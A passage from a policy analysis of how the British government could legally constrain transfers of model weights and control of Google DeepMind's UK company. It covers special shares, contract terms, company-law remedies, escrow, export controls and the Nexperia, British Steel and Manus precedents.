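| Who has the balance of power on the board? | Outside directors must outnumber the owner's representatives | The proxy holders |
| What does the owner keep? | Ownership, profits and a voice in the business | Ownership, profits and a say over a few major decisions |

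Outside directors and proxy holders must be US citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company or its owner. Under a proxy agreement, the owner must usually still approve a merger, a bankruptcy filing, the closure of the company or a sale of most of its assets. The government can therefore take day-to-day control away from the owner without confiscating the business.

BAE Systems, in which Britain has a special share, is subject to this regime. Its American subsidiary, BAE Systems, Inc., operates under a special security agreement that limits the parent's control. BAE has a strong reason to accept those limits, because the US defence department is one of its biggest customers.

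A contractor has to tell the government when it starts negotiating a takeover by a foreign interest. This is much earlier than a British special shareholder would normally hear, and it gives officials time to negotiate before the deal is final. If the company cannot agree on satisfactory measures, it can lose its clearance and become unable to win new classified work.

### Plans for services, communications and technology

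A board full of outsiders can do little if the parent runs the company's email and employs its engineers. The American agreements therefore come with detailed plans. An AI lab would need something similar, although the subjects would be different:

| American plan | What it covers | Equivalent for an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated operations plan | Services and staff shared with the parent's other companies | Recharged researchers, shared computing, payroll and legal work |
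| Electronic communications plan | Email, telephones and computer networks shared with the parent | Shared code, chat channels and access to training systems |
| Technology control plan | Who may see or receive protected technology | Who may copy, retrain, export or delete weights |
| Facilities location plan | Offices close to the parent's or in the same building | London teams that share a site with other Google staff |
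| Visitation rules | Approval and records of contact with the parent | Long secondments and joint research projects |

Shared services are allowed if the company can show that they don't give the parent a way around the agreement. For instance, a parent might process its subsidiary's payroll, as long as this doesn't reveal which employees work on a secret project.

A company under a proxy agreement must be able to operate as a viable business independently of its foreign owner. The UK company would fail this test, and an affiliated operations plan for it would have to cover practically everything it does.

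The government would have to choose between making the UK company more independent and putting firm conditions on what the group supplies to it. Making it more independent would mean moving employment contracts, servers and rights over models into it. Supply conditions would be cheaper but would depend on Alphabet complying with them.

### A set of terms for an AI lab

The following terms use the supply route, combining a special share in the UK company with a contract that also binds Alphabet and the group companies that control the lab's staff, computers and weights. The numbers are illustrative.

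```
PARTIES
The minister; Alphabet; Google LLC; DeepMind Holdings; the UK company;
and each group company that employs the lab's researchers, runs its
computers or controls its weights.
```

1. Parent's promise
   Alphabet will not, by action or omission, cause the UK company to
   breach its articles or this agreement. It will ensure that its
   other subsidiaries do not do so either.

2. New controllers
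   Alphabet must tell the minister in confidence when negotiations
   for a change of control begin. A new ultimate controller must
   sign this agreement before taking control or, if it cannot,
   within seven days. Alphabet stays bound until the minister
   releases it.

3. Supply
   The group will provide the UK company with at least 80% of its
   baseline research staff in Britain and 80% of its baseline share
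   of research computing, averaged over four quarters. It may end
   this commitment only by giving two years' notice.

4. Transfers
   The minister's consent is necessary before any company outside an
   approved list receives a full copy of listed weights, the right to
   retrain them, or control of their decryption keys. Copies that
   only answer customers' requests have standing consent.

5. Board
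   The UK company will have three outside directors approved by the
   minister, two directors chosen by Alphabet, and the person who
   leads the lab's research in Britain.

6. Separation plans
   The outside directors must approve plans for shared services,
   communications and access to technology, and report on them to
   the minister every year.

7. Missing signature or serious breach
   The UK company may not give other group companies new rights over
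   its weights or code. The ordinary share's votes pass to the special
   share. Existing research contracts and the supply of staff and
   computing continue.
```

The special share should protect clauses 5 and 7 in the articles, so that DeepMind Holdings cannot remove them by a vote. Clauses 1 to 4, which bind Alphabet and Google LLC, have to be in the contract. The approved list in clause 4 has to cover transfers by every party, including Google LLC.

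Clause 7 differs from the electricity licences because a ban on all new agreements with the group would deprive the UK company of work and researchers. The same ban would hurt an electricity company only a little, since it has its own network, staff and customers. It makes more sense to stop valuable things from leaving the lab while its normal business continues.

The word "omission" in clause 1 matters because the group can do a lot of damage by withholding things. Clause 3 still sets out the supply separately, to avoid arguments over whether a lower place in the computing queue counts as an omission.

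| Event | Effect under these terms |
|---|---|
| Alphabet begins talks with a buyer | The minister gets confidential notice |
| The buyer completes the takeover without signing | Alphabet remains bound; clause 7 applies after seven days |
| Alphabet sells DeepMind Holdings | The new ultimate controller must sign; Alphabet must maintain the supply until the minister releases it |
| Google cuts the lab's computing by half | Google breaches clause 3 once the four-quarter average falls below the limit |
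| Google LLC gives listed weights to a new sister company | It needs consent, even if it owns the weights |
| A California team trains a better model from scratch | No consent needed, unless it uses listed weights |
| Several senior researchers resign | The group must replace them if staff numbers fall below the limit |

The largest gap is that Alphabet could still train a new model outside the lab. The minister could also seek a promise that the lab would lead some share of the group's frontier models, but Alphabet would then lose the freedom to choose its best team for a project. It would probably resist this more than any limit on copying files.

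Confidential notice of merger talks would also carry a risk because it would give officials information that could move Alphabet's share price. Only a few people should receive the notice, and they should not trade Alphabet shares. The minister's ability to enforce rights against companies outside Britain would depend partly on which courts have jurisdiction over them, which is a reason to have Alphabet and Google LLC sign the contract themselves.

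### What separation would cost

Separate computers would be the largest cost. Research teams rarely need their maximum number of chips at the same moment, so a group can save money by sharing them. Suppose that the lab and another team each need 100,000 chips during a large training run and 40,000 at other times. If they take turns:

```
Shared computers:    100,000 +  40,000 = 140,000 chips
Separate computers:  100,000 + 100,000 = 200,000 chips
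```

Full separation would require 43% more chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the extra 60,000 would cost $1.8 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. A guaranteed share of a common pool, as in clause 3, avoids most of this expense, but the lab might still have to wait to start a large run if another team were using the machines.

Approvals would also slow research. Suppose a team in London sends new versions of a model's weights to California twice a week, and each transfer takes two working days to approve. If the recipients can't start until the approval arrives, they will wait four working days out of every five. Standing permission for named projects would remove nearly all the delay, but it would also let the two teams share most of what they know.

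Separation could make a lab's security worse in some respects. Google's central security team may be better at detecting intruders than a small team in the UK company, and a second set of servers gives attackers another target. A sensible technology plan would let the central team monitor the lab's systems without allowing it to export or alter the weights.

Some researchers might dislike the rules enough to leave or ask for a transfer to California. The supply promise would then require the group to hire replacements, but hiring the same number of less experienced people would not make up for the loss.

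### Why a parent might refuse

In each of the existing regimes, the parent gets something it badly wants:

| Regime | What the parent gets | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | Permission to own the company | Possibly the company itself |
| British electricity and water | A licensed monopoly with regular income | Money through fines, or in extreme cases the licence |
| American defence contracts | Access to classified work | The security clearance |

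Alphabet already owns the UK company and needs no special licence to run an AI lab in Britain, so a minister who asked it to sign these terms now would have to offer something in return, perhaps government contracts, access to public data or help with electricity for data centres. A takeover of Alphabet, or a large British acquisition by Google, would give ministers a better opportunity because they could require terms under the National Security and Investment Act if they found a security risk.

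Alphabet could also accept the terms and gradually put new projects elsewhere. Steel plants, water pipes and power lines are hard to move, so their owners eventually have to deal with the local government. An AI team is much easier to build up elsewhere, and more demanding terms would give Alphabet a stronger reason to do so.

There is little evidence that special shares put off investors. In the Herald-Star (2025), the Mergermarket analyst Reuben Miller warned that the U.S. Steel arrangement might discourage foreign investment because buyers could end up with the government as a partner. The Harvard Law Review article is more favourable to special shares but accepts that one could deter an acquisition that poses little risk. Nippon Steel still went ahead, but it was buying mills and customers that it couldn't easily get any other way, so its decision is a poor guide to what Alphabet would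 accept.

Alphabet would be more likely to accept a lighter version. The minister could drop the supply commitment and the outside directors, and ask only for notice of changes in control and major transfers, and a signature from any new parent. Alphabet would lose little by agreeing, and the government would at least know when to use its screening powers.

### The December 2025 memorandum

The British government already has a written understanding with Google about the lab. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* on 11 December 2025. It covers AI in public services, scientific research and security.

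Google would give the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, priority technical access to its frontier models. British scientists would get priority access to research systems such as AlphaEvolve and AlphaGenome. The two sides would also explore AI tools for schools and government departments, and support automated laboratories in the UK.

None of this is enforceable, because the memorandum is, under its own terms, voluntary and "not legally binding". It also creates no financial commitments. If Google stopped giving the institute access, the government could complain but could not sue for breach. Nor could the government use its contracts as leverage, because under the memorandum taking part neither helps nor harms Google in competing for them.

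The memorandum is between the Secretary of State and Google LLC, the US company, which it calls "Google DeepMind". Neither the UK company nor Alphabet is a party. Google LLC would be a better party to a binding agreement than the UK company, because it probably controls more of the lab's computers and weights. But it could not make promises on behalf of Alphabet or a future buyer of Alphabet.

The memorandum also does not cover a change of control, or moving staff, computing or weights out of Britain. Google could shift all of the lab's research to California and still provide everything the memorandum describes, because models trained in California can be tested in London.

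The memorandum leaves room for a binding agreement alongside it. The government could start with the existing commitment on model access, since Google has already accepted the idea and the institute would quickly notice if access stopped. It could ask Google LLC to make that commitment enforceable and Alphabet to guarantee it, then add a duty to tell ministers about major transfers.

The named signatories are Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. Hassabis gave up that title eight months later, which matters because a voluntary understanding, unlike a binding contract, depends a good deal on the people who made it. This one lasts for 36 months from the final signature, so it will expire around December 2028 unless the two sides renew it.

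## Stopping or reversing a transfer

Suppose the UK company's articles require the minister's consent before the company gives listed weights to another company. Its directors sign an agreement to give them to a sister company, E, without asking the minister. Whether the transfer stands depends on who controls E and how far the transfer has gone when the minister finds out.

### When a forbidden transfer still stands

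In Britain, *Companies Act 2006, Section 40* (2006) protects people who deal with a company in good faith by treating the directors' power to bind the company as free of any limit in its constitution, including its articles. The other party doesn't have to look for such limits. A court presumes good faith until someone proves otherwise, and knowing that the directors are exceeding their powers is not enough by itself to show bad faith.

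A veto therefore does not automatically undo a sale to an outsider. If the UK company sold a model to an unrelated French company without consent, the buyer would probably keep it, even if its lawyers had read the articles. U.S. Steel's charter voids actions taken without the necessary consent, but the same words in British articles would not stop a buyer who could rely on section 40 from keeping what it bought. The minister would have to prove more than that the buyer knew about the veto, for example that it had helped to design the deal to get round it.

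### Whether a sister company is an insider

Insiders get less protection. *Companies Act 2006, Section 41* (2006) lets the company cancel a transaction that depends on section 40 if the other party is one of its own directors, a director of its holding company, or someone connected with either. Whether or not the company cancels, the insider and the directors who authorised the transaction must hand over any gain and make good any loss. An insider that is not a director of the company avoids this liability if it can show that it didn't know the directors were exceeding their powers.

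Section 41 does not mention sister companies, so E is an insider only if it is connected with a director. Sharing a director with the UK company would not be enough. Part 10 of the Act generally connects a director with a company if the director holds at least 20% of its equity shares or controls more than 20% of its votes. Votes held through another company count if the director controls that company. For this purpose, a director who has any of a company's votes controls it if he and his fellow directors together have more than half.

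Page and Brin sit on the board of Alphabet, a holding company of the UK company. Each has more than 20% of Alphabet's votes, so Alphabet is connected with both. Together they have a majority, so each probably counts as controlling Alphabet and, through it, the votes in Google LLC and the other sister companies. If so, E is an insider.

But E's status then depends on the founders' majority. If they sold enough shares to lose it, or if a company whose directors own few shares bought Alphabet, E would probably become an outsider with the full protection of section 40. A change of control at Alphabet could therefore weaken the minister's position on transfers inside the group, even though E and the UK company had not changed.

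The company can also lose its right to cancel. This happens if:

- it can no longer get back the money or asset that it transferred;
- someone has compensated it for its loss;
- cancelling would harm an outsider who paid for rights in good faith without knowing of the breach; or
- the company has affirmed the transaction.

If E quickly licensed the weights to an unrelated customer, that customer might be able to keep its licence.

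The law on dividends gives little extra help. Transferring an asset to a group company for less than it is worth can be an unlawful distribution. But if the company has profits available to distribute, section 845 of the Act measures the distribution by the asset's book value, which for a model would probably be zero.

### Who could sue

The directors who signed the agreement with E have broken their section 171 duty to follow the constitution. *Breach of Directors Duties and Unlawful Preferences under section 239*, from the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, explains that directors owe this duty to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, and DeepMind Holdings chooses the board. The company also decides whether to cancel the transaction under section 41. The people who approved the transfer would therefore have to decide whether to challenge it.

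As a member, the minister has some ways round this:

- **A personal claim.** The minister can sue for breach of the special share's own rights. Damages would be small, because the share is worth £1, so the minister would want a court order instead.
- **A derivative claim.** A member can ask the court for permission to sue the directors on the company's behalf. The court must refuse if the company has already ratified what they did, and DeepMind Holdings has the only ordinary vote.
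- **An unfair prejudice petition.** A member can complain that the company's affairs are being run in a way that unfairly harms its interests. The court can make almost any order it thinks fit, but these cases can take a long time.

Any money the company won would also stay in the group. If E paid the UK company £500 million, DeepMind Holdings might be able to take it back as a dividend.

The sample terms in the previous section provide a quicker solution, because after a serious breach the ordinary share's votes pass to the special share. The minister could then appoint new directors, who could cancel the transaction and sue E. But the old directors might affirm the transaction first, or DeepMind Holdings might ratify it. The articles should make both steps ineffective without the minister's written consent.

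### Injunctions and their timing

Stopping a transfer is much better than suing over it afterwards. Section 40 preserves a member's right to ask a court to restrain an act beyond the directors' powers, but not if the act would meet a legal obligation arising from something the company had already done. The minister's best chance of stopping a transfer therefore ends when the company signs a binding agreement, which may be weeks before any files move.

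| Stage | What the minister can seek | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The directors plan the transfer | An injunction against signing | The minister may not know |
| The UK company signs | Cancellation by the company, if E is an insider | The parent's directors control the company |
| E receives the weights | Return and deletion | Nobody can easily prove that no copies remain |
| E trains a new model with them | An order covering the new model | It may be hard to trace |
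| An outsider buys rights in good faith | Money from E and the directors | The outsider probably keeps its rights |

The exception for existing obligations could be a serious problem in the UK company's case, because its service agreements with other Alphabet companies probably already require it to hand over its research results. If so, delivering a new model would fulfil an existing obligation, and the minister could not use this right to stop it, even if the model was trained after the agreement was signed. The government should insist on changing those agreements before it takes the share. A direct contractual promise from Alphabet and Google LLC would also help, because enforcing it would not depend on the powers of the UK company's directors.

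An English court can grant a temporary injunction within hours in an emergency, without hearing the other side first. It usually asks whether there is a serious issue to try, whether money would be adequate compensation, and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. The minister would have a good argument that money would be inadequate, since it cannot make a copied model secret again. But the court might require the government to promise to pay for any losses if the injunction turned out to be unjustified, and delaying a large training run could be expensive.

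Even a few hours may be too long. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each takes up two bytes, and the connection carries 10 billion bits per second:

```
1 trillion weights x 2 bytes x 8 bits = 16 trillion bits
16 trillion / 10 billion per second   = 1,600 seconds
```

Copying the model would take about 27 minutes. The articles should therefore require notice of a transfer, perhaps 20 working days, before the company signs anything, and the people who control the decryption keys should need a record of the minister's consent before they release a listed model.

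### Returning a factory and returning weights

If a court orders someone to return a factory, the old owner regains it and the person who took it loses it. Returning weights doesn't ensure that E loses them, because E can send the files back and keep a copy. The UK company, for its part, may never have lost its own copy.

A court can order E to delete its copies and have a senior manager swear that it has done so. An inspector could search the main servers and check access logs, but could miss any backups, copies on test machines, retrained versions and models trained on the original's outputs. A court order also can't remove what E's engineers have learned about how the model works.

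E might even use this as a defence, arguing that the real loss was the weights' secrecy, which nobody can restore, and that the company has therefore lost its right to cancel under section 41. The company could answer that the asset was the files and the licence, which E can still give up. It is unclear which argument a court would accept.

How much this matters depends on what the government wants. A surviving copy in Britain may be enough if the aim is for British researchers to keep using a model. But if the government wants to keep the model away from a hostile owner, it may fail if even one copy reaches that owner.

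### Escrow, retained copies and licences back

Three arrangements can preserve some use of a model after it leaves:

| Arrangement | What it preserves | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Retained copy: the UK company keeps the files | It can keep running and studying the model | The parent may delete the copy or cut off the computers |
| Escrow: an independent custodian holds a copy and releases it after an agreed event | A copy survives even if the group deletes its own | Anything newer than the last deposit |
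| Licence back: the recipient lets the UK company use the model | A legal right to run and alter it, and later versions if the contract includes them | The files, if the recipient refuses to supply them |

None of these stops E from using the model. They work best together, because a retained copy and a licence to alter it are each of limited use without the other.

Escrow is common for ordinary software, where customers worry that a supplier will go out of business. For an AI model, the deposit would have to include the weights, the code that runs them, the training code and enough documentation for a new team to understand them. The custodian should periodically load the model and check its answers against stored results, because a corrupted or incomplete deposit might otherwise go unnoticed until someone needed it. Google LLC would have to be a party to the escrow agreement if, as seems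 likely, it owns the Gemini weights.

The custodian's copy would be another target for thieves. One safeguard is to encrypt it and split the key between the custodian, the UK company and the government, so that any two of them can open it but none can alone. The parent could not then block a proper release, but the government and the custodian could also open the files together without a good reason, so the contract should define the release events narrowly.

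Storing the weights in escrow would be cheap, since a model with a trillion weights fits on a few ordinary disks. But escrow does not provide the large data centres and experienced staff needed to run the model for many users or train a successor.

### Nexperia and the Dutch order

In 2025 the Dutch government tried to stop an alleged transfer from Nexperia, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and makes simple chips for cars and other products. Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Zhang Xuezheng controlled Wingtech and was also Nexperia's chief executive.

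On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economics minister, made an order under the Goods Availability Act. In a letter to parliament (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), he accused Zhang of improperly moving equipment, money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company. Zhang controlled and mostly owned that company, which was outside the Nexperia group. Karremans also said there were plans to close or greatly shrink the European sites once enough had moved.

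The order barred Nexperia and 30 of its entities from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or personnel for a year, as Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order* reported. It was therefore much broader than a disposal clause and covered transactions of any size, though it did not affect the shares. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that the minister claimed the power to block and reverse decisions, but that the Act does not explain either power. This seems to give the minister wide discretion, which also makes the order easier to dispute.

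In a separate case, several of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears company disputes, on 1 October to investigate the company. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. The Dutch government denied responsibility for those measures in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), although the state joined the case to explain its order. Court papers showed that American officials had warned in June that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if Zhang stayed, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

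The court's measures are an example of suspended votes. Wingtech's holding company, Yuching, still owns the shares but has lost its majority at shareholder meetings while the case lasts. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that the court left Yuching one share so that the company could still attend meetings and see shareholder information.

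### China's response and the split

Nexperia makes its silicon wafers mostly in Germany and Britain, then ships them to Asia, where workers cut, package and test the chips. On 4 October China began requiring licences for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Customers ran short of chips, and some had to stop production.

Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after seven weeks, to help the talks with China. He also said Nexperia no longer showed signs of the behaviour that had led to the order. The company still had to tell him when it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

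By then Nexperia had effectively split. It has removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts, with effect from 1 October 2025, because it no longer controlled them. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that that year's one-off losses included a $448 million write-down of goodwill. In August 2026 the Chinese business said it had rebuilt a supply chain within China, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026).

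In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its emergency measures in place. It found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care, but has not decided whether there was mismanagement.

The two sides are also fighting in Chinese and Dutch courts. In May Wingtech sued in Dongguan for CNY8 billion ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control of Nexperia. The court later froze CNY2.1 billion of assets, as Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports. Nexperia has sued for $2 billion in Amsterdam, alleging that Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies built a competing supply chain. Wingtech rejects the allegations, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

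On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its Chinese claims and not to obstruct Nexperia's business. Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) also reports that the court-appointed officials are looking for possible investors in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and accept a minority stake in the rest. The officials say they are not currently preparing to sell a majority stake or divide the company.

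The Dutch authorities may have saved Nexperia's European factories, but after they intervened, the company lost its Chinese ones. A Dutch court could transfer the votes in a Dutch company within a few days, but more than a year later it still had not restored that company's control over managers in China. An English court could similarly take away DeepMind Holdings' votes without gaining control of servers in the United States, and DeepMind may have less in Britain to save than Nexperia had in Europe.

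### British Steel

Britain intervened at British Steel to prevent a closure, not a transfer. Its Chinese owner, Jingye, was considering shutting the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in the country that make steel from raw materials. A blast furnace can be permanently damaged if it cools without careful preparation, so the government had little time to act.

Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 in one day in April 2025. The Act let the business secretary order a steel company to keep specified equipment in use. If the company disobeyed, the business secretary could take over the equipment and enter the site, by force if necessary. The government took operational control of British Steel, but Jingye still owned it.

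That arrangement lasted about 15 months. On 16 July 2026 the government nationalised British Steel under a second Act. *UK government nationalizes British Steel, bringing company under public ownership* (The News International, 2026) identifies it as the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026. An independent evaluation will decide whether Jingye gets any compensation, according to *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (Kirka, 2026). Jingye says it invested more than £1.2 billion. *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (Arnoldi, 2026) reports that in August the company again demanded payment for all its losses, citing international law.

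Parliament could pass a similar law for an AI lab. The law would not depend on a special share or the lab's articles, and it could cover Google's other British companies, including those that employ the researchers. But the government could keep British Steel going because the furnaces and about 2,700 workers were in Scunthorpe. If a minister ordered the UK company to keep training a model, the company would need computers that it does not own. Unlike a blast furnace, the model's weights could also be moved abroad before Parliament met.

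### Manus and China's order to Meta

China went further and ordered two foreign companies to undo a completed deal. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing websites and writing reports. ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, according to the same article, the developer turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China. Meta bought Manus for $2 billion in December 2025.

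Formally, the sale took place outside China. Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots* points out that the buyer was a Delaware company and the seller's public-facing company was Singaporean. China investigated anyway, and on 27 April 2026 its economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to unwind it. Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) describes this as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under investment-review rules that took effect in 2021.

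The order came four months after the deal had closed, when Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, as the law firm O’Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026) noted. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, describes how the separation began:

1. At the start of June Meta cut off Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems.
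2. Meta's employees could no longer use Manus for internal projects.
3. An internal memo told them to move existing projects onto Meta's own systems and not to start new ones on Manus.
4. The founders tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back.

Reversing the sale affected customers too. In August Manus told users that it would have to delete some of the data they had created since the sale on 29 December, and that they had 12 days to download it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*. By early September Manus was independent again under its original founders, TechNode reported in *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

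A government can get the sale of an AI company reversed even when the buyer and seller are both registered abroad. China's power to do this probably came more from its control over the people involved than from its jurisdiction over the Singapore company. The Peninsula's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026) mentions media reports that Beijing had stopped two of the co-founders from leaving the country. Britain could not lawfully stop people from leaving to pressure Alphabet. Meta also chose not to fight the order, perhaps because a $2 billion purchase was not worth a long dispute.

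The reversal may not have restored everything. For five months Meta's engineers could learn how Manus worked, and the projects they moved to Meta's systems stayed with Meta. Manus also relied heavily on other companies' models, so its separation is a poor test of whether anyone can take back a model's weights.

### What is established and what is alleged

Reports of these disputes often treat accusations as facts. The evidence for each transfer is quite uneven:

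| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang moved Nexperia's money and technology to his own company | The Dutch minister's letter | Alleged; the investigation has not produced public findings |
| Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries | Its accounts; the court's account of the split | Established |
| Wingtech and others unlawfully built a rival supply chain | Nexperia's lawsuit; the Chinese business's own announcement of a new supply chain | The supply chain is acknowledged; its legality is disputed |
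| Meta acquired and integrated Manus | The companies' announcements | Established |
| Meta kept Manus's code or know-how after the separation | No direct public evidence | Unknown |

Governments usually have to act before they can prove much. The Dutch minister acted on warning signs, and an investigation that began months later has not yet established what happened. If a lab's articles let a minister act only after a transfer is proven, the weights will already be gone. A temporary freeze on reasonable suspicion, with a quick hearing afterwards, would be easier to justify than a forced sale on the same evidence.

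### Enforcing a British order against an American parent

An English court can easily give orders to DeepMind Holdings and the UK company, because both are British. If Alphabet and Google LLC agree by contract to the jurisdiction of the English courts, those courts can hear claims against them, but a judgment may still be hard to enforce in the United States.

No treaty in force requires American courts to enforce British judgments. Most states, including California and Delaware, have laws for enforcing foreign judgments that award money, but these laws do not cover fines, penalties, or an order to return or delete weights. An American judge could enforce such an order out of respect for the English court but would not have to.

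Arbitration might work better. Britain and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, under which courts generally enforce arbitration awards made in other member countries. A contract between the minister and Alphabet could send disputes to arbitration, let an emergency arbitrator freeze a transfer within a day or two, and allow either side to ask an American court for urgent help. An American court could still refuse to enforce an award that conflicted with US public policy.

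The English court could also fine a company that disobeyed it, or seize that company's assets in Britain. The amounts would have to be large to deter a group as rich as Alphabet. The €300 million limit on Wingtech's fines, about $330 million, equals roughly seven hours of Alphabet's turnover at $400 billion a year.

American courts might also make a conflicting order. Wingtech calls the Dutch ruling of November 2026 a cross-border anti-suit injunction, an order that stops someone from suing in another country. If Alphabet asked a Californian judge to declare that Google LLC owned the weights and could move them freely, the minister might ask an English court for the same kind of injunction. Google LLC could then be unable to obey both courts.

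### Export controls

Britain could use export controls to stop some transfers. Its export laws already cover technology sent abroad electronically, and ministers could add the weights of certain models to the control list. But these controls would apply only to copies that leave Britain, so they would not cover a model that Google LLC trained and kept in the United States.

American export controls could obstruct the return of a model's weights. If an arbitrator ordered Google LLC to send weights from California to the UK company, the transfer would be an export under US rules, even though both companies are in the same group, and the Commerce Department could require a licence. In January 2025 the department issued a rule controlling the weights of the most advanced closed models, with more favourable treatment for close allies such as Britain. In May it announced that it would not enforce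 the rule.

On 12 June 2026 the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This shows that American officials are willing to use these powers on a leading American developer, though not that they would stop Google from returning a model to its own British subsidiary, which would be a very different case.

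An American ban would probably also excuse Google LLC in an English court, because English judges generally will not enforce a contractual duty if performing it would be illegal in the country where it must be performed. The contract could still require Google LLC to apply for a licence at once and not to use the disputed weights in the meantime. Deleting E's copies would not involve an export, so the minister might be able to have them deleted even if the US government refused to let the weights leave.

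Keeping an escrow copy in Britain from the beginning would avoid a later export from California. But US export controls can still apply to American technology abroad, including when it passes from one user to another within the same country. The custodian might therefore need an American licence before handing the weights to the UK company's new owner. A British custodian with no business in the United States would be less exposed to American penalties than a large cloud company, so the choice of custodian could determine whether the minister gets the copy.
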